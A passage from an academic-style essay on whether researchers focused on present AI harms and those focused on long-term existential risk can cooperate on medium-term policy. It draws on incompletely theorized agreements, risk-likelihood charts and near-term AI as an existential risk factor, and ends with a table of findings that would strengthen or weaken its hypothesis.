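Presentists and futurists may be able to cooperate whether or not the hypothesis is true. Stix and Maas propose what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such an agreement suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

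For instance, presentists might support independent audits of AI systems to detect discrimination, while futurists might support them to detect dangerous capabilities. The two groups could campaign for the same law without sharing an interest in the medium term, so their success would not be evidence for the hypothesis.

Stix and Maas support their proposal with historical cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for a treaty in 1972. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public dispute in 2003, which Stix and Maas think reduced their political influence. These are only a few cases, and the treaty also depended on what the American and Soviet governments wanted. An agreement of this kind may also break down over details, such as whether auditors with a limited budget should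 check first for discrimination or for dangerous capabilities.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend that the groups discuss their priorities more openly. They also recommend the methods companies use to manage risk, which begin by placing each risk on a chart of likelihood and impact. They tentatively put human extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

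One of their examples belongs naturally in the medium term. If water and electricity systems rely more and more on AI, people might gradually lose control of them. A presentist could care about failures in public services, and a futurist could care about the loss of control.

The chart helps only people willing to use it. Loi and colleagues object that a probability of AGI comes from personal judgement, unlike the probability of a coin landing heads, and that putting numbers on it gives a false impression of precision. Sætra and Danaher admit that critics who suspect a sinister agenda behind talk of existential risk would probably refuse to fill in a chart. They still think such critics might cooperate on a few policies, as Stix and Maas propose.

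Another option is to stop separating the subjects. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other risks. This would help research on medium-term problems, since many of them could turn out to be either catastrophic or not.

### Existential risk from near-term AI

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give futurists a reason to care about AI well before AGI. They argue that near-term AI can be an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push countries to build and use more dangerous weapons. They use "existential" broadly, to include a permanent dystopia as well as human extinction.

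In one proposed pathway, governments come to believe they are in a race for AI. This belief makes them less willing to cooperate and more willing to neglect safety, and it could increase the chance of war. In another, AI surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens. Neither pathway requires a machine with general intelligence.

Loi and colleagues, starting from the presentist side, describe a similar sequence in which violations of human rights weaken democracy, weaker democracies find it harder to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate fail to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, though they acknowledge that their claim that futurists neglect such pathways needs empirical research.

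Every link in the pathway adds uncertainty. For example, if each of three links had a 20% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 0.8% chance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe in the coming century. A futurist could therefore accept that the pathway exists and still consider AGI far more important. But there may be many such pathways, and some could also make AGI more dangerous.

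In the model, their argument gives futurist interest a minimum value. If this minimum is at least h, futurists are interested from the beginning and there is no dead zone, however long AGI takes. The overlap then lasts until presentists lose interest, which is about year 11 when p is 8 and h is 0.25. This makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also makes the medium term less special, because presentists and futurists could already find common ground in today's AI.

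### What would change the verdict

The same finding can affect the two forms of the hypothesis differently.

| Finding | Normative form | Empirical form |
|---|---|---|
| Most people in both groups rate the same medium-term system as important | Little effect, since people can misjudge what follows from their values | Strongly supports it |
| Today's techniques and social issues last until AGI and influence it | Supports it | Little effect unless people expect it |
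| AGI takes so long that little from today survives | Weakens it | Weakens it if people expect the delay |
| Presentists dismiss future systems even when these closely resemble current ones | Little effect | Weakens it |
| Developers build AGI before any new form of AI | Refutes it, because there is no medium term | Refutes it for the same reason |
| Near-term AI raises existential risk, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue | Supports it if the effect is large and continues into the medium term | Little effect until futurists accept the argument |
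| Ethics and safety researchers seldom write papers together | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched |
| Existential warnings do not reduce public concern about present harms, as Hoes and Gilardi found | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched, but removes one objection to cooperation |
| Both groups support the same law for different reasons | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched |
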